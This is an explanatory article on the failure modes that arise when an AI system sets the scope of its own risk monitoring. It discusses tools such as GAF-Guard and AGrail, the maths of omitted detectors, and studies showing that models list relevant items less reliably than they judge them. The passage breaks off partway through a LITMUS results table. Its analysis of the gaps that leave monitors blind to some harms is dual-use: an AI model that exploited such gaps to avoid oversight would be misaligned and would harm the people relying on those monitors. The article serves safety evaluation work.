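# Failure modes when an AI system decides the scope of its own risk monitoring

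## What is an AI system deciding when it sets the scope of risk monitoring?

Risk monitoring, for an AI system, means checking its inputs, outputs and actions for signs of harm while people are using it. Each monitor checks for a particular kind of harm, such as leaked personal data or abusive language, so somebody must first decide which kinds to monitor or test a deployment for. This decision is the scoping step. Many companies leave it to people. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes approval processes in which business owners, compliance officers and ethics officers complete several manual steps before a new system goes live. Since 2024, researchers, many of them at IBM, have built tools that hand part or all of the scoping step to a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots.

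Suppose a company puts a chatbot on its website to answer customer complaints. The company has to choose which risks to watch for, such as the chatbot revealing one customer's data to another, treating some groups of customers worse than others, or inventing a refund policy. For each risk, it has to pick a detector (a model or rule that checks inputs, outputs or actions for one kind of risk while the system runs) and decide how sensitive to make it. It also has to decide whether an alarm makes the software block the reply, alert an employee or take the chatbot offline.

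The scoping step covers only the choice of risks, but detection and response both depend on it. An engineer can find out whether the company's detector for privacy leaks is weak by feeding it known leaks. But if nobody put unfair treatment on the list, the gap is hard to notice because there is no detector to test and no alarm to respond to.

### Chosen risks and relevant risks

A little notation helps to keep the possible errors apart. Let *u* be the use-case description, the text about a deployment from which the AI infers the relevant risks. Let *T* be the taxonomy, a fixed catalogue of risk categories, each of them a named kind of harm that a monitor can look for. The AI reads *u* and picks a set *S* of categories from *T*. Let *R* be the set of categories that are truly relevant to the deployment. Then:

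- an omission is a category in *R* that is missing from *S*;
- an over-inclusion is a category in *S* that does not belong to *R*;
- recall is the share of relevant categories that the AI chose, |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|;
- precision is the share of chosen categories that are relevant, |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*S*|.

Suppose five categories matter for the complaints chatbot: privacy loss, unfair discrimination, false statements, abusive language and prompt injection (text that a user plants to hijack the model's behaviour). The AI returns privacy loss, false statements, abusive language and copyright infringement. Its recall is 3/5 and its precision is 3/4. The company will spend money on a copyright detector it does not need and run no checks for discrimination or prompt injection.

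The AI may omit a category either by passing over it in the catalogue or because the catalogue lacks it. A test that scores the AI only against the entries in *T* will detect only the first kind of omission.

*R* is the difficult term because it depends on which risks count as relevant. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) treat relevance as a claim of the form "*r* is a risk in *u*" in *LITMUS*, a tool that searches published sources for evidence on whether a given risk applies to a given use. They point out that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about such a claim, because it depends partly on evidence and partly on a value judgement about which harms to consider. Any figure for recall therefore depends on someone's judgement of which risks are relevant.

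People can disagree about which risks are relevant to the same use of AI. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of AI in software development listed in three industry studies, by McKinsey, the Mindforge consortium, and UK Finance with Accenture. The studies name ten risks in total, six of which appear in all three. Hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact, appears only in Mindforge's list. Environmental impact appears only in UK Finance's, which leaves out malicious use. If all ten risks are relevant, McKinsey's and UK Finance's lists each have a recall of 0.7, and Mindforge's has a recall of 0.9.

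### The case for delegation

The strongest reason to automate scoping is that the right list of risks depends on the deployment. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hallucination, which matters a great deal when a model summarises search results and perhaps not at all when it helps a novelist brainstorm. The same model with the same error rate may be low-risk for summarising film reviews and high-risk for summarising contracts. A company with two hundred uses of one model would, in principle, need a separate list for each.

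In the LITMUS paper, Tirupathi and colleagues describe making those lists by hand as slow and error-prone. The catalogues are also long. The MIT risk taxonomy alone collates 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). Piorkowski and colleagues doubt that any one person in an organisation will know the details of every risk, when each applies and how to mitigate it.

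The figure of 1,725 entries makes the argument from length look stronger than it is. The version of the MIT taxonomy that LITMUS uses sorts risks into 24 categories, which a person can read through in a few minutes. The effort lies in working out whether each one applies. Piorkowski and colleagues drew on a panel of five AI risk researchers, each with at least five years' experience, to write down the conditions under which just five risks become relevant, and ended up with fourteen conditions across three questionnaires. An LLM could save much of that labour if it can supply the panel's knowledge. Piorkowski and colleagues expect that people will go on deciding which risks matter, at least in the near term, with tools to inform them.

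An alternative to selecting risks is to check for all of them. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) rejects this as "untenable" for the tests that companies run before deployment, because there are so many kinds of risk. It adds that checking for toxic language would be excessive for a model that only extracts names and dates from documents. This is a good argument for narrowing the list, but it does not settle who should narrow it, and a company could still check for a few categories of risk in every system.

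### How GAF-Guard gets from a description to a monitor

GAF-Guard, which IBM researchers published in July 2025, covers every step from a description to live monitoring. It consists of several AI agents, here LLM programs that each handle one task, and an orchestrator that passes work between them. Its developers tested it on customer complaints, among other use cases, so the example above applies directly.

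In GAF-Guard, the company first enters a description of its use case. An LLM uses the description to fill in a questionnaire, which asks, for example, who the intended users are and what task the AI performs. The company can add questions and show the model worked examples of good answers. Another agent then takes each question and answer in turn, combines them with the description, and names the risks that the combination suggests. GAF-Guard merges the results into one list. This is the scoping step, and it relies on only a few sentences from the company and a model's interpretation of them.

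A person then sees the answers and the list and can correct either. If the person changes only the answers, the risk agent runs again on the new ones. Tirupathi and colleagues treat this feedback as crucial to monitoring efficiently and in line with policy. Whether reviewers catch missing items is an empirical question.

After the review, GAF-Guard sets up its monitors. Granite Guardian, an IBM model trained to recognise several kinds of risk, checks users' prompts and the chatbot's replies for the risks on the list. Separate monitors check for drift, meaning here prompts that stray from the intended use. For one kind of drift monitor, an agent invents prompts that do and do not fit the company's description, and an LLM uses these examples to classify real prompts. If a monitor finds risk or drift, an incident-reporting agent notifies the user.

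If no monitor finds anything, the orchestrator receives the message that the model is "operating within normal parameters". But the monitors have established only that they detected none of the selected risks and that the prompts stayed on topic. For example, the complaints chatbot might offer smaller refunds to customers who write in poor English. If unfair discrimination is not on the list of selected risks, the complaints are on topic, and the replies are polite, no monitor will flag the problem. The orchestrator will then receive the same message as it would for a chatbot that treats everyone alike.

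The evaluation does not show how often this might happen. One part tests drift detection on invented prompts from software development. The best method, in which an LLM scores each prompt for relevance, was right 86% of the time. An LLM given no examples labeled every prompt relevant. These results, like the published Granite Guardian benchmarks that the paper cites, measure how well a detector performs once someone has decided to use it.

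The other part measures the workflow as a whole. Tirupathi and colleagues recorded ten trajectories, which are logs of the agents' tasks and answers, and used an LLM judge to compare them with reference trajectories that people had prepared. They scored the results with a metric from τ-bench, a test of how reliably AI agents behave over repeated attempts. The metric counts a success only if every run succeeds, and for the customer-complaints case the score was 0.92 for one run, 0.88 for two and 0.87 for three.

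Neither part reports recall for the list of risks. A missing risk might have lowered a trajectory's score, since the logs include the agents' answers, but the paper gives no separate figure for this and does not explain how anyone established that the reference lists were complete. Consistency is a poor substitute for recall, because an agent that leaves discrimination off its list on every run is perfectly consistent. In an appendix, the developers acknowledge that GAF-Guard has no theoretical guarantee of detecting all potential risks, and that this could be a problem if a company deploys it without human feedback. Their risk agent ran on Granite 3.2, an eight-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. A frontier model might well produce better lists, but the paper has no baseline for measuring the improvement.

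### The tools underneath

GAF-Guard's agents get their risks from Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source IBM library now called AI Atlas Nexus. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe a system with nine taxonomies, including IBM's own AI Risk Atlas, the MIT repository and a framework from the US standards agency NIST. A user describes a use case, then chooses a taxonomy and an LLM judge (an LLM that grades or classifies text) to pick out the relevant risks. The library then uses a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to look up each risk's benchmarks, recommended actions and equivalents in other taxonomies, along with a detector for some risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), from outside IBM, counts the AI Risk Atlas among the most operationally serious published frameworks, although the Eticas taxonomy is itself one of the library's resources.

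The links matter because many risks in these catalogues have no detector. For example, IBM's taxonomy includes a lack of transparency about training data, which no filter on a chatbot's replies can detect. The set of risks under live monitoring is therefore smaller than *S*, and a company that assumes its monitors cover the full list will be wrong. Tirupathi and colleagues do not say what GAF-Guard does with a listed risk that Granite Guardian cannot recognise.

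In IBM's *Risk identification*, a notebook that demonstrates the library, the function that picks the risks also takes an optional limit on how many it returns. By default, the model chooses the number. The notebook sets the limit to five in its example, an assistant that summarises claims and drafts replies for customer support staff.

If the AI may return at most *k* risks, recall cannot exceed *k*/|*R*|. With a cap of five and twelve relevant risks, even a perfect model scores 0.42 and leaves out seven. Twelve is a plausible number, since one call in the same notebook includes a worked example that lists twelve risks for a medical chatbot, and then asks for no more than five. A short list is easier to read and act on, but a cap makes the model identify the highest-ranking risks rather than the relevant ones, and the output doesn't show the user whether any relevant risks were left out.

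The list of twelve risks in that worked example omits privacy, even though the chatbot gives advice based on patients' medical histories. It does include incomplete advice, data bias and five entries about transparency or access to data. In a walk-through by Vejsbjerg and colleagues, the list for a nearly identical chatbot includes data privacy and confabulation, another word for hallucination. Some difference is to be expected because that list uses NIST's taxonomy and the worked example uses IBM's, but IBM's taxonomy does have entries for personal information. Most people would count the missing privacy risk as an omission, and the model is supposed to learn from this example.

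Daly and colleagues designed the Usage Governance Advisor, an earlier IBM system, to help people approve a deployment. It too turns a description into a completed questionnaire, and an LLM judge connects the answers to risks and rates each risk as high, medium or low. The system then recommends a model, tests only for the prioritised risks, and suggests guardrails. In a shorter paper on the same system, Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues explain that a risk can lose its priority, as toxic language does when a model only sorts inputs into classes and outsiders have no access to it.

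That reasoning depends on the accuracy of the answers it starts from. In a test on 42 artificial use cases, the Advisor's questionnaire model answered 81% of yes-or-no questions correctly with worked examples and 60% without them. One question on the questionnaire is whether the context contains personal information. A wrong "no" there would remove the main reason for putting privacy on the list, even if the judge that picks the risks worked correctly. Daly and colleagues also tested how well an LLM extracts facts for the knowledge graph, but they did not test the list of risks.

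### Proposing, activating and writing checks

These systems delegate the scoping step to different degrees. In those that delegate least, the AI proposes a list and a person approves it before it takes effect. When someone uses Risk Atlas Nexus through its web page, for example, the LLM makes a first assessment and the user reviews it. Bagehorn and colleagues, however, expect that companies can largely automate risk identification, with human sign-off "only when necessary", and they foresee pipelines that run from identifying risks to online monitoring.

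At the next degree, the AI's list switches on detectors directly. GAF-Guard has the components to do this, and human review is the only step between its list and its monitors. If a company skips the review, or approves the list without checking it, the AI goes from proposing monitors to activating them without any change to the code.

At the furthest degree, the AI writes its safety checks as it goes along, so a person cannot approve a list of them in advance. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail of this type for agents that operate computers, websites and databases. Suppose a user tells an agent to move a file into a folder that already contains a file of the same name. Before the agent acts, an LLM called the Analyzer searches a memory for checks it used on similar actions. It can revise or merge these checks or write new ones, and in this case it might write a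 check on whether the move will overwrite anything. A second copy of the same LLM, the Executor, deletes any checks it considers redundant, incorrect or likely to block a legitimate action. It carries out the rest, either by reasoning or by calling a tool that inspects the file system. If any check gives an unsafe result, the guardrail blocks the action. It then stores the checks that the Executor did not delete in the memory for later use.

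People still set the outer limits by choosing the categories that the Analyzer must stay within. By default, these are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Within those categories the AI decides what to check, and it can narrow the scope either when the Analyzer fails to propose a check or when the Executor deletes one.

Luo and colleagues came closer than the IBM teams to measuring completeness. For actions on shopping and booking websites, they knew which checks were correct because the rules came with the dataset. They filled the memory with irrelevant checks and tracked how similar it became to the correct set. The similarity rose and levelled off after about four rounds. But the correct set had only one check for a simple action and two for a complex one. On a database of intensive-care patients, the correct answer was too complicated to express as a single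 check, so they measured whether three runs with different starting points arrived at the same memory. The resulting memories were more than 95% similar. As with GAF-Guard's trajectories, this measures agreement between runs, which could all be missing the same checks.

### When the AI sets the scope for itself

The AI that picks the risks doesn't have to be the AI being monitored. In GAF-Guard's published set-up, a Granite model writes the list of risks for whatever LLM the company has deployed. But the library lets the company connect an LLM of its choice to the function that picks the risks, and a company that already pays for one model may well use it for both jobs. AGrail also separates the guard from the agent, giving the guard its own instructions and memory, but in some of the tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4o ran both.

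In other designs the overlap is deliberate. AgentGuard, a 2025 framework by Jizhou Chen and Samuel Lee Cong, has an agent's own orchestrator look for unsafe ways of using its tools and generate the safety constraints. This is practical because the orchestrator already has information about what the tools can do, but the two roles can fail together. If a model does not recognise smaller refunds for some customers as discrimination when it writes to them, it is unlikely to put discrimination on the list of things to check.

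## Why does a risk left off the list go unnoticed?

A company can test only the detectors it has built. A risk left off the list has no detector, so test results can look excellent while a large share of the harm goes undetected.

### The cost of a missing detector

Let *w*ᵢ be the share of a deployment's total harm that comes from risk *i*. Let *s*ᵢ be the sensitivity of its detector, meaning the share of that harm the detector catches. The share of all harm that the company detects is the sum over the relevant risks:

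*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

An omitted risk has no detector, so its *s*ᵢ is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the complaints chatbot has five relevant risks, each causing a fifth of the harm, and each detector catches 95% of the harm from its risk. With all five detectors running, *D* is 5 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 95%. If the AI leaves unfair discrimination off the list, *D* falls to 4 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 76%. An engineer who tests the four remaining detectors will still find that each one catches 95%.

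Perfecting those four detectors would raise *D* only to 80%. Adding a discrimination detector that caught only half the discrimination would instead raise it to 86%, and any sensitivity above 20% would raise *D* more than perfecting the other four.

With equal risks and equally good detectors, *D* is recall multiplied by sensitivity. Real risks are unequal, so leaving out one that causes half of the harm would cut detection to 47.5%, while omitting one that causes a hundredth of it would barely matter. Detectors also overlap a little. One for abusive language would catch discriminatory replies that contain slurs, but it would miss a polite one that offers a smaller refund.

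To measure *D* itself, the company needs evidence of harm that does not come from its own detectors, such as customer complaints about the chatbot or a random sample of conversations that staff read. Software like GAF-Guard uses only its alarms as evidence and treats their absence as normal operation.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in their filings. Of the 1,901 incidents it could match, half belonged to types of risk missing from the disclosures when risks were divided into 24 types. The missing share drops to 42% with seven broad domains, and to 26% if a disclosure of any AI harm counts as a match. Broader categories make the same disclosures look more complete. For example, surveillance shares a domain with cyberattacks, so a company that discloses only cyberattacks gets credit for both. Disclosing a risk is different from monitoring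 it, and incidents vary in how much harm they do, but a monitoring list with broad headings could mislead its readers in the same way. If the only detector under "malicious use" is for cyberattacks, surveillance will go undetected even though it comes under the same heading.

### Judging one word and listing them all

The arithmetic shows the effect of an omission but not how often an AI makes one. The most thorough evidence on how often this happens comes from work on words and computer code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting the same knowledge out of a language model.

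The main experiment had 240 items, each with fifteen English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has eight or more letters". In the judging task, the model saw one word and said whether it fitted the rule. In the listing task, it saw all fifteen words and was asked to list every one that fitted. A short program can work out the right answers, so they are not open to dispute. In the notation used for risks, the fifteen words are the taxonomy *T*, the words that fit are the relevant set *R*, and the model's answer is the chosen set *S*.

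Judging takes one decision about one word. Listing takes a series of decisions, because after each word the model must either pick another or stop. Chen and colleagues write the probability of a list *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ as a product:

*p*(list) = *p*(stop | *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ) × Π *p*(*e*ᵢ | *e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁)

The probability of each word depends on the instructions and on what the model has written so far. The procedure doesn't require the model to consider every word before it stops, so it can leave a word out without having rejected it. Similarly, an AI that returns four risks from a catalogue of 24 may not have decided against the other 20.

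Chen and colleagues scored both tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For a list, it equals 2|*S* ∩ *R*| / (|*S*| + |*R*|). The example list for the complaints chatbot, with three of five relevant risks and one irrelevant one, would score 6/9, or 0.67. These are the scores for the word lists:

| Model | Judging one word | Listing the whole set |
|---|---|---|
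| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Larger models in Qwen2.5, an open family from Alibaba, did better at both judging and listing, but they still scored lower at listing. The gap was 0.34 for the smallest model and 0.25 to 0.29 for the others. A second version of the experiment used whole numbers and rules such as "is prime". In that version, the Qwen models scored 0.94 to 1.00 at judging but only 0.66 to 0.79 at listing, so not knowing which numbers fit the rules cannot explain much of the gap.

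When the two commercial models used reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering, even a low effort setting closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and left a gap of only 0.035 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues think that the intermediate steps let a model apply the rule to one word at a time, so that it judges each word before it writes the list. A company that runs its scoping step on a reasoning model should therefore not expect scores like Qwen's. GAF-Guard's published version, which uses an eight-billion-parameter model, is closer to the top of the table.

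### What goes wrong in a list

Models can fail by listing the wrong words as well as by stopping too early. In a side experiment, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 5.5 words per list when only 4.9 fitted the rule, so its lists were long enough but contained wrong words. For the smallest model, 42% of what it wrote did not appear among the fifteen words at all. The low scores in the table therefore reflect wrong inclusions as well as omissions, and a listing score of 0.48 does not mean that half of the set was missing.

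Chen and colleagues also tried a checkbox format. The model had to write every word with "true" or "false" beside it, which removed the decision about when to stop. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the smallest model, from 0.34 to 0.36 for the next and from 0.40 to 0.53 for the 14-billion-parameter model. All three still scored at least 0.23 lower than when they judged each word separately.

The researchers did not run the checkbox format on the largest Qwen model, but a similar test suggests that it would have gained more. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.71 when asked to label all fifteen words yes or no in a single reply, 0.72 when it judged the words separately, and 0.48 when it wrote a free list. For that model, nearly all of the loss came from the request to write a list, which many risk tools also make.

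The models did best when they wrote the rule instead of the list. Chen and colleagues asked for a short Python function that accepts the right words, then ran it on the fifteen candidates. The three smaller Qwen models scored between 0.98 and 1.00, including the one that had scored 0.26 with a list. They clearly understood the rule and failed only when they had to list the matching words. But the prompt had already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate "ends in s" into code. Someone who asks an AI which risks are relevant usually has no such rule to give it.

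Repeated attempts reduce omissions up to a point. When the researchers pooled sixteen lists of the words from the 72-billion-parameter model, recall rose from 0.54 to 0.84. GAF-Guard may benefit similarly, because it produces risks separately for each question on its questionnaire and merges them. But pooling also collects mistakes, and the models were bad at removing their own. When Chen and colleagues had each Qwen model make ten attempts at a set and then judge every candidate in the pool, most of the models did no better than with a single attempt.

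### Sets without a simple rule

Synonyms are harder than double letters because no short rule identifies them. One task was to list words meaning "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies". WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied the answers, has three: archetype, original and pilot. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the first two, along with "template", "prototype", "master" and several others, but left out "pilot". A reader checking the list might well object to "copy", which the model also included, but few would notice that "pilot" is missing.

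On the synonym items, models scored between 0.15 and 0.25 when listing and between 0.33 and 0.79 when judging. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so some answers marked wrong are correct. Recall is therefore more reliable than precision, and it rose from 0.23 for the smallest model to 0.58 for the largest. Any reference list of relevant risks would also have gaps, which is a reason to be careful with precision scores for scoping tools.

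The third kind of set was computer programs. A test suite is a collection of checks that a program must pass, so it effectively defines the set of programs it accepts. Chen and colleagues gave models written descriptions of 164 programming problems and asked for a test suite for each. Qwen models that could judge individual programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The suites usually rejected correct programs because of an invented requirement or a wrong expected answer. One suite required an error message for badly formed input, which was not in the description, and so rejected the problem's own reference solution.

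Reasoning improved test suites less reliably than it improved word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, still 0.10 below its score for judging. GPT-5.1's suites went from 0.56 to 0.48, a drop that may be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. The test-suite results show how models can go wrong when they have to work out a standard from a description, as an AI does when it reads about a deployment and infers its risks. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting items in a catalogue, which the test-suite results do not show.

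### Why reviewers find extra items more easily than missing ones

An AI's poor risk lists would matter less if a reviewer could fix them, but missing risks are harder to spot than irrelevant ones. A reviewer can check whether each of the four risks on the complaints chatbot's list applies, and find that copyright infringement does not. Discrimination is missing from the list, so the reviewer would have to think of it unprompted to notice the omission.

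Chen and colleagues give a short proof of this. They consider a reviewer that perfectly judges any item it asks about, and two possible sets of relevant risks. The sets agree about everything on the list, but only one includes discrimination. Until the reviewer asks about discrimination, it gets the same answers in both cases. It therefore cannot certify that the list is complete unless it checks every item left off the list or has some outside information, such as the number of risks there should be.

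In risk monitoring, the proof applies more strongly to risks missing from the taxonomy than to risks in it. If the taxonomy has 24 categories and the AI chose four, a perfect reviewer can find every omission among them by asking twenty more questions. No fixed number of questions can find every risk that the taxonomy itself lacks, because the possibilities are unlimited. The proof also assumes that the reviewer starts from the AI's list. A reviewer who starts from the full taxonomy can identify each category the AI left out.

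Chen and colleagues then tested model reviewers on 240 synonym items. For each item, the reviewer saw one of three lists: the correct one, the correct one plus two wrong words, or the correct one minus two right words. It had to name what to remove and what to add. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

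The largest Qwen model had a much higher recovery rate, finding 37.5% of the missing words, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to each list that was already correct, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. When a reviewer suggests additions to nearly every list, a suggestion is weak evidence that something is missing.

False alarms matter even more in the results for GPT-5.1. On the word lists, where it could see all fifteen candidates, it caught 94% of planted over-inclusions and 64% of planted omissions. But it also proposed removing something from 64% of the correct lists and adding something to 54%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 0.30 for over-inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, and the omission figure is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. For synonyms, the corrected omission figure was −0.27, because GPT-5.1 proposed additions to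 84% of complete lists but recovered 57% of the missing words.

This subtraction probably understates GPT-5.1's skill, because naming the exact missing word is harder than proposing any addition at all, so a negative score does not mean that it did worse than guessing. The same objection applies to the correction for over-inclusions, but those still scored higher on both kinds of item. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning on listing and on writing test suites but not on review, so a reviewer that works through the candidates one by one might close some of the gap.

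The difference matters when a reviewer cleans up an AI's list by striking out items. Deleting copyright infringement from the complaints chatbot's list raises precision from 3/4 to 3/3 but leaves recall at 3/5. The list looks more carefully considered, but *D* has not changed.

### Omissions in use

Chen and colleagues first encountered the problem in a working product that generated school test questions. The data cover 43,227 scored items written by ten language models. The fill-in-the-blank questions needed a complete list of acceptable answers. A commercial evaluator checked the items and attributed 316 of 2,586 failures to a missing answer and 33 to a wrong answer on the list. The product also had the models critically review their own answer lists. Over successive rounds, the lists had fewer wrong answers but more missing ones.

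The ratio deserves less weight than the experiments. When the evaluator re-graded fill-in-the-blank items it had marked as failures, it marked only 25% of them as failures again. It may also propose additions to lists that need none, as GPT-5.1 did as a reviewer, which would inflate the count of omissions. Chen and colleagues treat the data as evidence of direction only, and suggest that people re-check 50 to 100 of the failures without seeing the evaluator's labels.

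In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of training a model with an incomplete list of correct answers. They trained two copies of a small Qwen model to give synonyms, rewarding one for any word on a list written by a larger Qwen model and the other for any word in the WordNet entry. Scored against WordNet, the first copy ended at 73% correct and the second at 91%. This comparison favours the second copy, because its rewards also came from WordNet. On a number task with exact answers, where the model-written lists were nearly complete, the difference shrank to 1.9 points.

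In both tasks, the copy trained on the model-written list improved when scored against that list, but nothing in the training process could show how much better it might have done. The company that measures 95% on four detectors has the same problem, because its score covers only the risks on its own incomplete list.

### Information from outside the list

Comparing a risk list with an outside reference can reveal gaps that the list itself cannot. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* has a table showing which other frameworks recognise each of its categories, but a category missing from the taxonomy has no row in that table. The taxonomy's developers therefore also searched it for each of the twelve risk areas in a NIST framework. Seven had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and intellectual property was a gap. This check depends on the quality of the outside list, and it would still miss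 a risk absent from both.

Known correct answers can serve the same purpose. Chen and colleagues discarded every test suite that rejected a program they knew to be correct. Wrongful rejections of other correct programs fell from 58–92% to 5% or less for most of the models, but only 5–39% of the suites remained. An AI could similarly be tested on a deployment whose relevant risks people have already agreed on. If it misses some of those risks, nobody should trust its list for a new deployment.

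Sometimes a system has information showing that its answer is incomplete but does not report it. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that are allowed to read only some of the relevant documents, and uses the term "unsafe completeness" for presenting an incomplete result as complete. In a due diligence test, two simple systems gave equally accurate answers, but the one that silently left out the forbidden documents presented every incomplete answer as complete, while the one that added a warning never did. A scoping tool could give such a warning when a limit on the number of risks cuts its list short, but not when the missing risk never came up.

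### Missing lines and missing symptoms

Models can also miss omissions when they have the complete text to compare against. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged an F1 of 71%. They also tested three models on finding inserted lines, and these scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

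Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism, which looks up relevant pieces of the text a model has read. A deleted line leaves nothing to look up. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they marked where each line was missing, which supports this explanation. Their models date from early 2025, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The explanation may still be relevant to risk monitoring, because a risk that an AI leaves off a list also has no marker in its place.

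More recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" write up consultations and a second model often checks the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In some pairs, they removed a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy, and in the others they added or altered one. The LLM judge read the transcript and scored each note, and the researchers counted how often the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half.

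Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting omissions, on a scale where guessing would score 0.50. Neither taking several votes nor letting another program rewrite the prompt helped much. Explicitly telling one judge to report omissions raised its score by 0.05. A larger reasoning budget raised another judge's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved detection of added and altered facts, so the gap did not close.

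Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped most, and reached 0.79. Even so, the best method that Fox and colleagues considered usable caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. In an earlier study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difference may be specific to machines.

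Almost every method tried failed to catch one kind of omission. When a fact was missing from its proper place in the note but still appeared under another heading, the judges did no better than chance. Risk lists might have a similar problem. The medical-chatbot example in IBM's notebook has several entries about data but none about privacy, and a reviewer who sees "data" so often may assume that someone has dealt with privacy.

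The medical judges had an easier job than a risk reviewer in one respect, because the transcript contained every missing fact. A use-case description rarely includes the risks, so a reviewer has to infer them before checking whether the list omits any.

### Is "relevant to this deployment" a rule?

The scoping step resembles the word lists because a fixed taxonomy shows the model every candidate risk. It also resembles the test suites because the model has to derive the standard from a prose description. Reasoning nearly closed the gap on the word lists but was unreliable on the test suites, so how far the word-list results apply to scoping depends on which of the two the set of relevant risks is more like.

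Some categories almost have a rule for when they apply. Privacy is relevant if the system handles personal data, and prompt injection is relevant if outsiders can feed text to the model. Piorkowski and colleagues' panel managed to write such conditions for five risks. If a company gives the AI conditions for every category, a reasoning model can work through them in turn, and its list should be about as accurate as its separate judgements. But someone has to write the conditions first, and a mistake in them will produce the same omission every time.

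Other categories are hard to treat this way because they depend on the value judgements that Tirupathi and colleagues describe. Two people who agree that a word ends in "s" can read the same description of a complaints chatbot, agree on every fact in it, and still disagree about whether slightly slower service for some customers counts as unfair discrimination.

The available figures on disagreement support this less than they seem to. In the human check of LITMUS, three experts agreed on 72% of their answers, but they were asked whether a risk scenario fitted the description and whether a source supported it, not whether the risk deserved a monitor. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports that annotators judged 93% of an LLM's listed risks to be correct, with an agreement score of only 25%. That score is an intraclass correlation, which compares differences between items with differences between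 annotators, so it can be low even when annotators seldom disagree if nearly every item is correct.

The 93% is also limited because it is a share of only the risks on the list. It measures precision, and an annotator can mark every listed risk as correct without considering which risks are missing.

Risk lists also differ from the word lists in a way that reasoning cannot remove. A word contains everything the model needs to judge it, but a chatbot's description may omit that many of its customers write in a second language. Without that fact, the model may rule out discrimination as a risk even when asked about it directly. Judging each category separately would prevent the AI from skipping one, but it would not supply missing facts.

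"Relevant to this deployment" is a usable rule for some risk categories and a matter of judgement for others. Reasoning should help most with risks that have a clear trigger, such as personal data, and least with those that depend on a view about what counts as harm. LLMs often seem to have the knowledge needed to recognise relevant risks. When Tirupathi and colleagues asked an LLM about one named risk at a time, it missed very few of those that real incidents had shown to matter. This fits the pattern of models judging items better than they list them, but none of these studies had the same model do both for the same deployments, so the size of the gap for risks is still unknown.

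## How much does the list change with the wording of the request?

Two employees could ask the same AI about the complaints chatbot, one writing "Is privacy loss a risk here?" and the other "Is it right that privacy loss is not a risk here?" Both are asking the same thing, so the answers should agree. If they don't, the AI shows prompt sensitivity, meaning that its answer depends on wording that makes no difference to the question. Much of this variation is harmless, such as a different order of risks or a different explanation, but it matters for monitoring when it adds a category to the list or removes one.

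In the most direct test, Tirupathi and colleagues gave LITMUS, IBM's evidence-search tool, every case twice, once as an assertion and once as a denial.

### The same risk, asserted and denied

LITMUS starts from a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a complaints chatbot". An LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the chatbot's job, and LITMUS runs a web search for each. A probabilistic model then uses the search results to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. LITMUS accepts the original claim if the results support more than half of the smaller ones.

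For cases where a risk applies, the researchers took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. An LLM rewrote each incident as a short description of the system's purpose, leaving out what went wrong. No database records risks that do not apply, so ChatGPT wrote 120 more cases, five for each of the 24 categories in the MIT taxonomy. One of these pairs environmental harm with an offline spell-checker that uses a fixed dictionary.

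For comparison, the researchers put the same claims to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. These are the results for both systems:

| System | Wording | Relevant risks found | Relevant risks missed | False alarms | Irrelevant risks ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is a risk" | 199 | 1 | 32 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is not a risk" | 200 | 0 | 55 | 65 |
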